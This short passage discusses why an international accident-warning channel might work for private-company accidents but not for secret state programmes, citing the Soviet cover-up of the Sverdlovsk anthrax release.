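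The channel may work for an accident at a private company, because the government can blame the company and ask for help. After an accident in a secret state programme, an honest warning would reveal the programme. The Soviet government hid its programme after the anthrax release in Sverdlovsk by blaming the outbreak on contaminated meat.
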